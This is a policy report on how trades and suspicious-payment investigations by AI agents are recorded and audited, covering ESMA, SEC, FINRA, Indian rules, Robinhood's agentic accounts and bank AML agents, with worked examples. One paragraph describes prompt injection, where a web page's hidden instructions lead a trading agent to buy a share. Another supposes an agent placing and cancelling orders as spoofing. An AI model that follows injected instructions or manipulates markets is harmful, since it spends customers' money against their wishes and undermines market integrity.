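Neither MiFID II nor Regulation 2017/589 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies two existing duties to it. Firms must review their algorithms every year, and ESMA wants national regulators to check whether that review takes AI into account. Firms must also ensure that their compliance staff understand in general terms how the algorithms work. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

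The demand for an explanation would go well beyond the order record, but the briefing does not define an adequate explanation, and an agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong. According to the briefing, trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually.

Many firms would rent an agent's model from another company. ESMA holds an investment firm "fully and solely responsible" for third-party algorithms it uses. The firm's contract should give it access to data, test documents and records, and the firm must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It can suspend trading by cutting the agent's connection to its order system. Access to a model developer's test documents is harder to obtain, particularly for a small firm that buys a standard service. ESMA accepts that a firm may rely on a supplier's contractual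 promises for technical requirements it cannot meet itself, but the firm is still responsible if the supplier breaks those promises.

The briefing is most detailed on pre-trade controls, which Rule 15c3-5 also requires in the United States. Firms need limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages and repeated automatic execution. ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which firms must have and traders cannot override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. If a firm splits a large order into smaller ones, it should check the size of the original, the size of each part and the running total of the parts. ESMA says that checking the total is meant to prevent loops in the executing algorithm, as happened at Knight.

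ESMA adds that firms using AI should set limits that account for the full range of possible trading signals. Some traders already use generative AI to produce signals that conventional software then acts on, often without a person intervening. A limit based on the signals seen in testing may be too loose for a model that can respond differently the next day. These controls also apply regardless of the identifier in the order record, so they can stop a bad order even if the firm has assigned the wrong one.

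### The American and Indian systems, and the objections to them

The US Consolidated Audit Trail records less about algorithms than European order records do, but more about an order's route. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, two years after a flash crash that regulators had struggled to reconstruct. Exchanges and brokers report each order in US-listed shares and options to one database, which links the order's events across firms and to a customer account. The SEC's rule does not require an algorithm identifier, so an American investigator could follow client 4471's order from broker to exchange but would have to ask the firm whether an agent had produced it.

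Brokers have objected to the system's cost, which has exceeded $200 million a year, and privacy campaigners have objected to a government-ordered database of ordinary investors' trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the plan for dividing the costs. Law360 reported that the SEC has since considered scrapping the system in its present form.

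In India, exchanges register retail customers' algorithms and issue the identifier that every algorithmic order carries. The Securities and Exchange Board of India set out these rules in February 2025, and they have applied to all brokers since April 2026. If users cannot see or reproduce an algorithm's logic, its provider must register it again whenever the logic changes. A commercial trading agent would probably fall under this rule, so its provider could not keep an old identifier for a new strategy. As in Europe, it is unclear whether a model update changes the "logic".

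Customers who write their own algorithms and send no more than ten orders a second do not have to register them individually. Their orders carry a generic identifier, which shows that an algorithm was used but not which one. This spares small users the cost of registration and lets them keep their strategies private. It also means a slow, home-made AI agent, which may be the least tested kind, leaves one of the least specific records.

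European records also raise privacy questions, since Shah's national identifier would go to the exchange with every order Shah decided on. But the main complaint in the EU is about cost. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) found that firms often report the same transaction several times, under MiFIR and under separate rules for derivatives and securities lending. It recommends a single framework in which firms report each transaction once. Authorities could then reuse the data for different purposes, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) explains. ESMA wants to keep the data that supervisors use and reconsider fields of little value. It has not yet chosen the fields for the new transaction report, so the two codes could be kept, dropped or extended with a version number.

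## Robinhood's accounts for customers' own AI agents

On 27 May 2026 the US brokerage firm Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. A customer picks an agent that another company runs, so the customer, that company and the broker each hold part of the trace. Knight, by contrast, ran the software that traded in its name and could have kept a complete record of what that software did.

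### How the accounts work

Robinhood calls the service Agentic Trading. The customer opens a brokerage account separate from their other holdings and moves money into it. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the agent can trade only with that money. The customer gets a notification of every trade, sees a live feed of the agent's activity and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day.

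The agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside software. Robinhood runs an MCP server, a program that gives agents a list of tools and runs the ones they call. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has instructions for connecting Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and several programming assistants. A connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in the agentic account.

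An early version of Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Seven look up information such as prices, holdings and past orders. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, and the other two place and cancel orders. Robinhood presents the simulation as optional. An agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking.

The Information reported in July that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, mostly to experiment, and that Robinhood had already added options to the shares that agents could originally trade. Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had opened an account by 29 September, and that agents were using the tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per customer. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on 27 October that the accounts held more than $250 million,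 according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That is roughly $1,700 per customer, using the September count, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform.

Robinhood has since built agents into its own app. Customers choose a model from one of several AI companies, and the app asks them to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Customers can still connect outside agents, which now also work with Robinhood Legend, the firm's platform for active traders. By October, the product's web page, *Put institutional power to work*, carried risk warnings for crypto as well as options. The comparison site Finder lists futures and event contracts (bets on outcomes such as election results) as not yet supported.

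### One trade and three sets of records

One of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy $100 of ROAR, an invented stock, whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer types this into an AI company's app and tells the agent not to ask for approval. ROAR closed at $50.00 the day before. The agent gets a quote of $51.20 at 10:05 and another of $50.10 at 11:40. The price has fallen 2.1% since 10:05, so the agent buys. But the customer meant a fall from the previous close, and $50.10 is slightly above it.

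The table shows who would probably hold each part of the trace. It is an inference from how MCP works, since the server receives an agent's tool calls but not the conversation that led to them.

| Part of the trace | Customer | AI provider | Robinhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, and permission to trade without asking | In the chat history, unless deleted | Yes, for as long as its terms allow | No |
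| Model version and settings | Often just the model's name | Yes | No |
| Quote requests and the prices sent back | If the agent displays them | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's interpretation of "2% in a day" | If the agent explains it | Yes, if it keeps the model's reasoning | No |
| Order for $100 of ROAR | In the activity feed | Yes | Yes |
| Routing and execution price | Price on the trade confirmation | Price, if the agent looks it up | Yes |

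A customer who runs the agent from a program on their own computer may hold more than this. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Robinhood states in its revised privacy policy that it collects IP addresses, device identifiers and usage logs whether a customer logs in directly or through an outside agent.

Robinhood's records would therefore show two correct quotes and an order that its server carried out correctly. A program could easily check whether ROAR was 2% below its previous close at 11:40, because Robinhood's server supplied both prices. But Robinhood has no reason to run that check, because it doesn't know what the customer asked for. The AI provider knows, but has no duty to check the trade. Someone has to compare the instruction with the prices to see the mistake, and the customer is best placed to obtain both.

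The gap is wider if someone else has interfered with the agent. An agent that reads the news before trading may read a web page with hidden instructions to buy a particular share, an attack known as prompt injection. Robinhood would receive an order that looked ordinary. The evidence of the attack would be in the AI provider's copy of what the agent read, and the attacker could have changed the web page by the time anyone looked.

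Robinhood has a more complete record of what the agents inside its own app do. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the feature before its release, states that the firm logs and keeps all prompts, outputs and actions, and the agent's stored memory of the user. The company that supplies the model processes this data under a contract with Robinhood. The terms for ordinary customers may differ, but if they are similar, Robinhood could compare the ROAR customer's instruction with the trade without asking anyone else for records.

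### What Robinhood's promise and disclaimer mean in a dispute

In its launch statement, Robinhood told customers that if a trade "looks off", its support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do", see what the agent did and help resolve the dispute. In the legal notice below the statement, Robinhood said that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers assume all risk for their orders. The disclaimer was still on the product's web page in October.

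The two statements are compatible, because a firm can examine records after a complaint without having watched the agent beforehand. But it is unclear how Robinhood could keep the promise for an outside agent. Staff can see that the agent requested $100 of ROAR, but they could see the customer's own words only if the agent passed them on with each order or the customer sent in the chat. Robinhood did not explain at the launch which it had in mind.

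If the ROAR customer asked for the $100 back, they could argue that Robinhood had offered to review the instruction, and that the offer was misleading if Robinhood cannot do so. FINRA's rules prohibit brokers from making misleading statements to customers. Robinhood could reply that the customer chose the agent, told it not to ask for approval and accepted a warning that agents may misinterpret instructions. Robinhood would probably have the stronger case on the trade itself, because its server did what the agent requested. The customer's remaining complaint would be against the AI provider, which doesn't have a broker's duties to its users.

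Suppose instead that Robinhood's server had wrongly given the previous close as $52.00. The agent would have calculated a fall of 3.7% and bought the shares, as the customer wanted it to do after such a fall. The disclaimer covers agents' errors, but this error would be Robinhood's. Robinhood's log of the quote would be the main evidence, and the AI provider would hold a second copy. Having the records split between two companies helps the customer in this case, because Robinhood could not alter its log without creating a mismatch with the provider's.

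The disclaimer also can't remove Robinhood's legal duties as a broker. The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules made under it. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, point out that Robinhood's terms leave the harder regulatory questions open, such as whether an agent that picks shares is giving investment advice and, if so, whether the adviser is the agent's developer or the platform. Rules against market manipulation depend on intent. An agent might repeatedly place and cancel orders, which is illegal "spoofing" if the trader intended to cancel from the start. The broker's records would show the orders and cancellations, but an investigator would need the customer's prompt and the agent's messages to judge intent.

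One customer's dispute may not settle any of this for other customers, because Robinhood's customer agreement has an arbitration clause and arbitrators in US brokerage cases rarely publish detailed reasons.

### What American brokers have to record

Two SEC rules govern brokers' records. Rule 17a-3 specifies which records a broker must make. For every customer order, executed or not, the broker must record the terms, the account, the time of receipt, the time of entry, the execution price, and any change or cancellation. It must also identify anyone else who entered the order on the customer's behalf, or note that the customer entered it electronically.

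An AI agent fits neither description well, because it is not a person and the customer did not enter the order. Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, so it could reasonably give an agent's order the same note as one the customer entered. The rule has no equivalent of Europe's algorithm identifiers. The separate account helps an investigator see which orders may have come from an agent, but it does not identify the agent or its model.

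Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep order records and business communications for three years, and its main ledgers for six. Until the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The amendment added an audit-trail option, which lets a broker use a system that allows changes if the system keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it, and can recreate the original.

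If an employee changed the ROAR order from $100 to $1,000, for example, the system would have to preserve both figures, the time of the change and the employee's identity. The SEC's "audit trail" is therefore the editing history of a record, which is much narrower than a trace of an agent's run. The requirement protects records a broker has made, but doesn't require the broker to record the customer's prompt. The audit trail also can't establish that the original entry was true.

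FINRA's Rule 3110 separately requires each broker to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suits its business. The rule is mainly about people who work for the firm, not customers' agents. Robinhood can truthfully state that it does not supervise the agents. But it built the server, chose the tools and takes the orders, so it still has to supervise that part of its business, for instance by looking for signs of manipulation in agentic accounts.

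### The dispute over prompts and intermediate steps

Lawyers disagree about how much of an agent's work a broker must keep. The argument for keeping prompts is that Rule 17a-3 covers instructions to buy or sell securities as well as formal orders, and Rule 17a-4 covers all communications a broker sends or receives about its business. A prompt telling an agent to buy ROAR is an instruction in any ordinary sense. But with an outside agent, the AI provider receives the prompt and the broker does not, so the broker's duty probably begins with the tool call. A call that places an order is clearly a record, but a quote request or a simulated order is harder to classify.

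The argument is stronger for agents inside the broker's own app, because the broker receives the prompt. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, notes that a chatbot's outputs may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on who receives them. Each category has its own review and retention requirements.

Diana and colleagues also think it is hard for a firm to avoid keeping its customers' exchanges with a chatbot, but they find the case for keeping employees' exchanges weaker. They think an AI output that shows a compliance process took place may be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. They note that a firm usually keeps only the final version of a document but has to keep communications even if they are not final. A firm must therefore keep an agent's intermediate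 message, such as one saying it is "watching ROAR for a 2% fall", if the message is a communication, but may not have to if it is a working note.

Without clear guidance, firms are improvising. Some keep internal AI chats in their ordinary office software rather than a formal archive, and delay deleting them so they can produce them if a regulator asks.

The main objection to a broad definition is the volume of records. At thirty million tool uses a day, a broker that kept them all for three years would hold about 33 billion. Most are presumably requests for prices and balances that led to no trade. There are fewer prompts, but they are more private, since people may tell an agent about a divorce or an illness when explaining why they need money.

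Brokers are also wary because the SEC has fined many of them for failing to keep business messages that employees sent on personal phones. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC chief texting crackdown went too far* (2025) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as telling the head of a brokerage industry group that the agency has to address the uncertainty over electronic messages. He had earlier said that some record-keeping cases used resources out of proportion to any harm to investors. An SEC under Atkins is therefore unlikely to demand every intermediate output.

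In the ROAR case, an investigator would need the instruction, the two quotes and the order, but not the rest of that day's tool calls. A rule that required keeping the instruction and the steps leading to each order would preserve most of the useful evidence in a small fraction of the data. It would miss cases where an agent should have traded and didn't, because there would be no order to identify which steps to keep.

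### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA publishes an oversight report each year to help brokers plan their compliance work. The 2026 edition was the first with a section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, which lists auditability among the risks of agents. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" how to track agents' actions and decisions, monitor their access to systems and data, and restrict what they can do, as well as where to involve a person. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that FINRA asked firms in January 2026 to describe their own approaches.

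*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that limited auditability may add to the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation. The 2027 edition of its oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests more specific safeguards, including detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down.

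FINRA also suggests that agents have no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, while Robinhood's service exists to give agents access to trading. The suggestion seems to concern agents that brokers use in their own work, so it probably does not apply to customers' agents. This distinction makes some sense, because a customer risks only their own money, whereas a broker's agent could affect every client. But it also means that FINRA's most detailed advice on logs may not cover customers' agents, which are already placing trades.

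Neither edition creates a new duty to log what agents do. FINRA phrases its advice on agents as things to consider, and it would need SEC approval for a new rule to make any of this binding. The guidance still matters because Rule 3110 requires a "reasonably designed" system and an examiner needs some idea of what is reasonable. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the 2026 report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing. A broker that keeps no logs of its own agents would not break a logging rule, but it might struggle to show that it had supervised them.

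### The questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, seven members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent Atkins 13 questions about trading by AI agents and asked for written answers by 31 July. Their letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) does not name Robinhood but repeats its disclaimer almost word for word. The members wrote that AI developers have worked largely outside securities regulation, and that their systems' output can be hard to reproduce and audit.

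Five of the questions bear on records. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of existing law.

| No. | What the members asked | What existing law suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as transaction logs and order-size limits? | Brokers must already record each order, but not an agent's steps |
| 6 | Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties, including books and records? | No, because the record rules make no exception for such orders |
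| 8 | Will agents, or the people who provide them, have to keep records of transactions and recommendations? | Only if the provider counts as a broker or adviser, which is unsettled |
| 9 | Has the SEC analysed whether AI models can comply with the rules, including those on books and records? | Only the SEC can answer |
| 13 | Does the SEC have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act? | The SEC can change its rules for brokers, but its power over AI developers is less clear |

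Question 8 matters most for the ROAR customer, because the AI provider holds the instruction and the agent's interpretation of it. If the provider is not a broker or an adviser, the SEC's record rules don't require it to keep these records, and it can delete them under its own terms.

*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that the SEC had published no reply by 13 August. It describes this as unsurprising, because the members belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late or privately. Atkins had also discussed AI agents in a speech in May and said that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy.

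### Existing rules or new ones

Supporters of relying on existing rules can point out that those rules already cover the order, the broker's messages and the broker's supervision. The sums are small, and customers decide how much to put at risk. A rule based on the ten original tools would also be out of date already, because Robinhood added options and put agents inside its own app between May and October. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, warned that the SEC can smother innovation if it is too slow, too rigid or too suspicious of novelty.

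The case for new rules is that the trace is divided among different parties. Atkins's principle works for an agent that a broker builds and offers itself, but the elmerdata.ai post argues that it is unclear who deployed an outside agent, since a developer supplied it, the customer connected it and the broker gave it an account. The post also raises the concern that companies' terms of service will settle the question by default while regulators wait. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expect that the SEC may decide who is an adviser through individual enforcement cases, which could take years of litigation. In the meantime, providers may delete evidence of why an agent traded.

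The members of Congress want the SEC to revisit a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, which covered conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. A much smaller change might be enough for traceability. The SEC could require brokers that accept orders from outside agents to record the customer's standing instruction, the agent's name and version, and whether the customer approved the trade. The customer could confirm the instruction in the broker's app, so the broker would not have to rely on the agent to report it accurately.

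Robinhood's server could then have tested the ROAR order before executing it. The customer would have had to specify on the confirmation screen whether the 2% fall was from the previous close or from any earlier price that day, which would have given the server a rule to apply. An instruction to buy promising technology shares would be much harder to turn into a rule, so storing it would mainly help an arbitrator afterwards. Storing instructions would also give brokers more of their customers' private information, and some customers may have chosen an outside agent partly to avoid that.

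## AI agents that investigate suspicious payments for banks

A bank that investigates its own customers' payments can keep nearly the whole trace, while Robinhood sees only part of what an outside agent does. The payments, the customer's file, the agent's queries and the final report are all in the bank's systems. But federal law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, so the customer, who is best placed to spot a mistake in it, never sees it.

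### From an alert to a report

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspected money laundering and other crimes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). US financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026).

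Many investigations start with an alert from software that compares payments with fixed rules or scores them with a statistical model. An investigator looks at the customer's profile, earlier payments and the people on the other side of those payments, then closes the alert or opens a case. If the case gives the bank reason to suspect a crime, someone drafts a report and a compliance officer decides whether to file it. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it has no suspect.

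A bank may have to report a payment simply because it is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. Where an investigator searched therefore matters as much as what they found.

The form includes a free-text narrative of the suspicious behaviour. Investigators have traditionally compiled it by hand from transaction details and customer information. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes this process as slow, subjective and inconsistent.

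Agents now do some of the research and writing. *AMLBench* (2026), a set of test cases built from real incidents on blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies), includes an example of a research agent. The agent starts with a case identifier, a time window and some initial clues. In each round, the language model receives guidance on tracing funds, a description of the available queries and the case history. It then chooses one or more queries or submits its findings. The agent adds each query's result to the history, which the model uses to make its next choice.

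The history at the end of the last round contains most of what a trace needs, because it records the queries and their results in order. A bank would need to add the model version and any human approvals. Early mistakes can also spread through the loop, since a query about the wrong account in round two can determine where the agent looks in rounds three to ten.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) divides the drafting among several agents. One plans the work, another identifies the likely type of crime, a third gathers outside information and a fourth checks the draft against compliance requirements. A separate layer protects sensitive data, and another agent evaluates the quality of the narrative as it develops. This evaluation may improve the writing, but a model's opinion of a draft does not verify that the draft is accurate. In Gurram's experiment with corrupted tool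 calls, a panel of language models detected only a small part of the damage that recomputation revealed.

### What the tests and deployments have found

Banks mostly report how much time they save. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In Hong Kong, banks tested generative AI in a trial programme run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator. The time to prepare a suspicious transaction report, the local equivalent of the American form, fell by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. The banks also tested ways to reduce invented output (HKMA, 2025).

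These figures don't measure the quality of the investigations. A bank that halves its research time but misses more criminals is worse off, and it may take years to find out.

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes a test of 14 AI models on anti-money-laundering investigations, in which the best model passed 43% of the time. A bank that relied on such a model would have to correct more than half of its investigations without knowing in advance which ones. A bank's own agent may do better or worse than the model alone, depending on its data and tools. The pass rate also doesn't distinguish between suspecting an innocent customer and clearing a guilty one.

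*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of sorting alerts, including rule-based software, conventional machine learning, a language model working alone and a language model that retrieves evidence first. It tests them on labelled alerts or on simulated alerts with known answers. It also estimates workload by measuring the share of alerts each system marks for monitoring or escalation when it has to catch a fixed proportion of the genuine cases. A bank could use this measure to tell whether its agent saved time without missing more genuine cases.

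An agent that retrieves records can cite them in its draft, but a sentence that cites a genuine record can still be false, for example because the record covers the wrong dates.

### What the bank has to keep

FinCEN requires banks to keep a copy of each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. The bank doesn't attach the documents to the report, but the law treats them as part of the filing. FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and the bank's regulators can ask for them.

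FinCEN's 2007 guidance defined supporting documents as all records that helped the institution decide that it had to file a suspicious activity report. Under that definition, the results of an agent's queries count as supporting documents, and so does the agent's summary if the compliance officer relied on it. It is less clear whether the prompt and the model version count, because they shaped the summary but are not evidence about the customer. A bank that kept only the account statements and the final report might satisfy the rule but be unable to find out why its agent had made a mistake.

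*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* finds that FinCEN offers no guidance on how to use a model's output in the narrative. Banks therefore do not know whether listing the factors behind a model's score would be an adequate explanation.

The bank is responsible for filing, even if software drafted the report. It must also designate a person to coordinate and monitor its daily compliance with the Act, and its management must inform the board of the reports it files. The bank lists a contact office on the form, so the name of the person who approved a particular report may appear only in the bank's internal records.

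That person can face personal consequences. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on the former compliance chief of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, partly for failing to ensure that the company filed reports on agents it had reason to suspect. The case ended in 2017 with a $250,000 payment and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer firms. A compliance officer who approves an AI agent's drafts without reading them takes a similar risk. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks could immediately name the one person, rather than a committee or department, accountable for each agent in a critical process.

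### One alert and a four-sentence draft

In this fictitious example, M. Cole, a café worker who reported an income of $1,900 a month, opened an account at a US bank in March 2026. The bank's software flags any personal account that receives money from ten or more people in a week and then sends most of it elsewhere. It flags Cole's account on Friday 18 September, and an AI agent investigates.

| No. | Agent's query | Result |
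|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer profile | Café worker, reported income $1,900 a month, account opened 2 March |
| 2 | Payments received, 14 to 18 September | Monday: 3 payments, $4,500. Tuesday: 4, $6,200. Wednesday: 2, $3,100. Thursday: 3, $4,800. All from different people |
| 3 | Payments sent, same dates | One wire on Friday: $17,800 to a company in Portugal |
| 4 | Earlier payments from the same 12 people, last 90 days | None |

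The agent then drafts this narrative:

1. From 14 to 17 September 2026, 12 people paid the customer a total of $18,600.
2. None of them had paid the customer before.
3. On 18 September the customer wired $17,800, or 96% of this sum, to a company in Portugal, which is unusual for someone with an income of $1,900 a month.
4. The customer was probably moving the proceeds of fraud for someone else.

A program with access to the bank's payment data can test much of this, but not all.

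| Statement | Can a program recompute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people paid $18,600 | Yes, by counting the senders and adding the payments | Correct |
| None had paid before | Yes, by searching the account's full history | False: two of them paid Cole in April |
| Cole wired $17,800, or 96% | Yes: 17,800 ÷ 18,600 = 95.7% | Correct |
| Income of $1,900 a month | Only that Cole reported it | Matches the profile |
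| The wire is unusual | Partly, by comparing it with earlier wires, but someone has to decide what counts as unusual | Judgement |
| Cole was moving the proceeds of fraud | No | Judgement |

A compliance officer could easily miss the error in the second sentence even with the agent's trace on the screen, because the query returned "None" and the draft matches that result. To catch the error, the officer would have to notice that the query covered only 90 days and the account had been open for more than six months. A program can check that if a sentence contains "none", "never" or "before", the query behind it covers the whole life of the account.

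The error matters because the April payments make an innocent explanation more likely. Cole may have been collecting money from friends for a group holiday, and the Portuguese company may be a tour operator. The agent never looked up the company. A reviewer would probably notice this by asking what else could explain the payments, but not by recomputing the figures. The reviewer could also have the bank ask Cole what the money was for, as long as nobody revealed that the bank was considering a report.

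The police want to know why the bank was suspicious, so it would be better to keep the inference in the draft's fourth sentence, even though deleting it would make the draft easier to verify. It would also be better to label it as an inference, list the facts for and against it and record who adopted it. In Cole's case, the facts against it include the two payments in April.

*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes a stricter link between the draft and the data. Each statement about a suspicious transaction must correspond to a number that measures how much the transaction contributed to a fraud model's score. The system leaves out any statement whose number is below a set threshold.

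This would prevent a language model from adding a transaction that did not contribute to the alert. But the number shows what influenced the fraud model, which could be wrong. The threshold could also remove evidence in the customer's favour. For example, the April payments would probably lower Cole's score, so a system that kept only statements with high positive numbers would drop them.

A program without a language model can also invent evidence. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that drafts parts of a report from the changes to the data that would have prevented an alert. Some of these changes concern specific payments, while others concern only an overall indicator, such as the number of senders in a week. The system used one sentence template for both and produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". Its developers then wrote a separate template for indicators, which states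 that they do not identify any payment. Checking that every sentence about payments refers to at least one real payment would have stopped the original sentence. It would not have caught the agent's "none", because that answer was about missing payments. Sources cited in a written report need a similar check against the originals, since they can also be invented, as in Deloitte's 2025 compliance review.

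### Tracing reported figures to their source

Large banks already have to meet a similar standard in their internal risk reports. In 2013 the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, published its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. It requires a bank to reconcile its risk data with the original sources, document how it combines the data, explain any manual steps and validate the resulting reports.

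A director who reads a total in a risk report should be able to have someone trace it through every calculation to the original records. Cole's $18,600, for example, traces back to four daily totals and then to 12 payments. If an agent copies the figure from its own earlier summary, the link to those records is lost, even if the figure is right. A bank can avoid this by having a conventional program insert each number directly from the query result and store the query's identifier beside it.

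BCBS 239 was written for the world's largest banks and depends on national supervisors to enforce it. It covers reports on a bank's risks, so it does not apply directly to a suspicious activity report about one customer. But it is relevant to the summary figures that a compliance department gives its board, such as how many alerts an agent closed in a quarter.

The standard has also proved hard to meet. In 2023, seven years after the deadline for most of the banks, the Basel Committee found that only two of 31 large banks complied fully with all the principles. Many banks had old systems that did not work together. An agent that draws on those systems will have the same gaps in its data, and readers may miss them because its summary is fluent.

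### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued new guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can result from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve published the guidance as letter SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

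The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, which for 15 years had shaped how banks test and document their models. It also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying the earlier principles to anti-money-laundering systems. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

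A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers conventional statistical models and other forms of AI. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A fixed rule flagged Cole's account, so the guidance probably covers neither the rule nor the agent that investigated the account. If a statistical score had flagged it, the guidance would have covered the score but not the agent.

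The footnote that sets out this exclusion also states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that files late because its agent closed the alert has broken the same reporting rule as if an employee had closed it. Stanley (2026) similarly argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face up to the risks without waiting for definitive guidance.

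A bank could voluntarily apply much of the guidance to its agents. The guidance recommends validating a model before first use, monitoring it afterwards and understanding products bought from outside suppliers, even when the supplier withholds the code. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes, which is difficult for suspicious activity reports because a bank seldom learns whether the customer it reported was a criminal.

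The exclusion makes sense because detailed rules for agents could be out of date within months. But it means banks have lost the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models just as agents are starting to do that work, and nothing equivalent has replaced it. In Europe, the AI Act also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the three regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request would ask for comments and impose no duties. In June, the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned, and the regulators had apparently not published it by early December.

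Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and do not require particular practices.

The OCC went further on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The OCC (2026) intends it mainly for generative and agentic systems. One of its 16 components is documentation and auditability. The framework ranks risk by the consequences of failure and the authority a bank hands over, not by how advanced the software is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

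By that logic, an agent that drafts a report for an officer to review needs fewer controls than one that closes alerts alone. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework distinguishes between a person who approves each output and one who monitors the system and can intervene. The framework also treats prompts, outputs and logs as data whose quality and retention a bank may need to manage. But it sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that kept no record of its agent's work would not violate it.

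### Alerts that an agent closes

When a bank files a report, the police can compare it with the supporting documents and with what they know from other sources, but if the bank decides not to file, nobody outside it receives anything. The customer does not complain, and the victims of the crime do not know that an alert existed.

The rule on keeping supporting documents applies only once a bank files a report, so it does not cover alerts that the bank closes without filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that the law does not require banks to document a decision not to file, and said that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to document it. Banks must still keep many payment records, but those do not show what an agent looked at before it closed an alert.

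Suppose the agent in Cole's case had searched for outgoing payments from the wrong account. It would have found none, concluded that Cole still had the money and closed the alert. A short statement such as "no onward transfer found" would look reasonable, and only the trace would contain the wrong account number.

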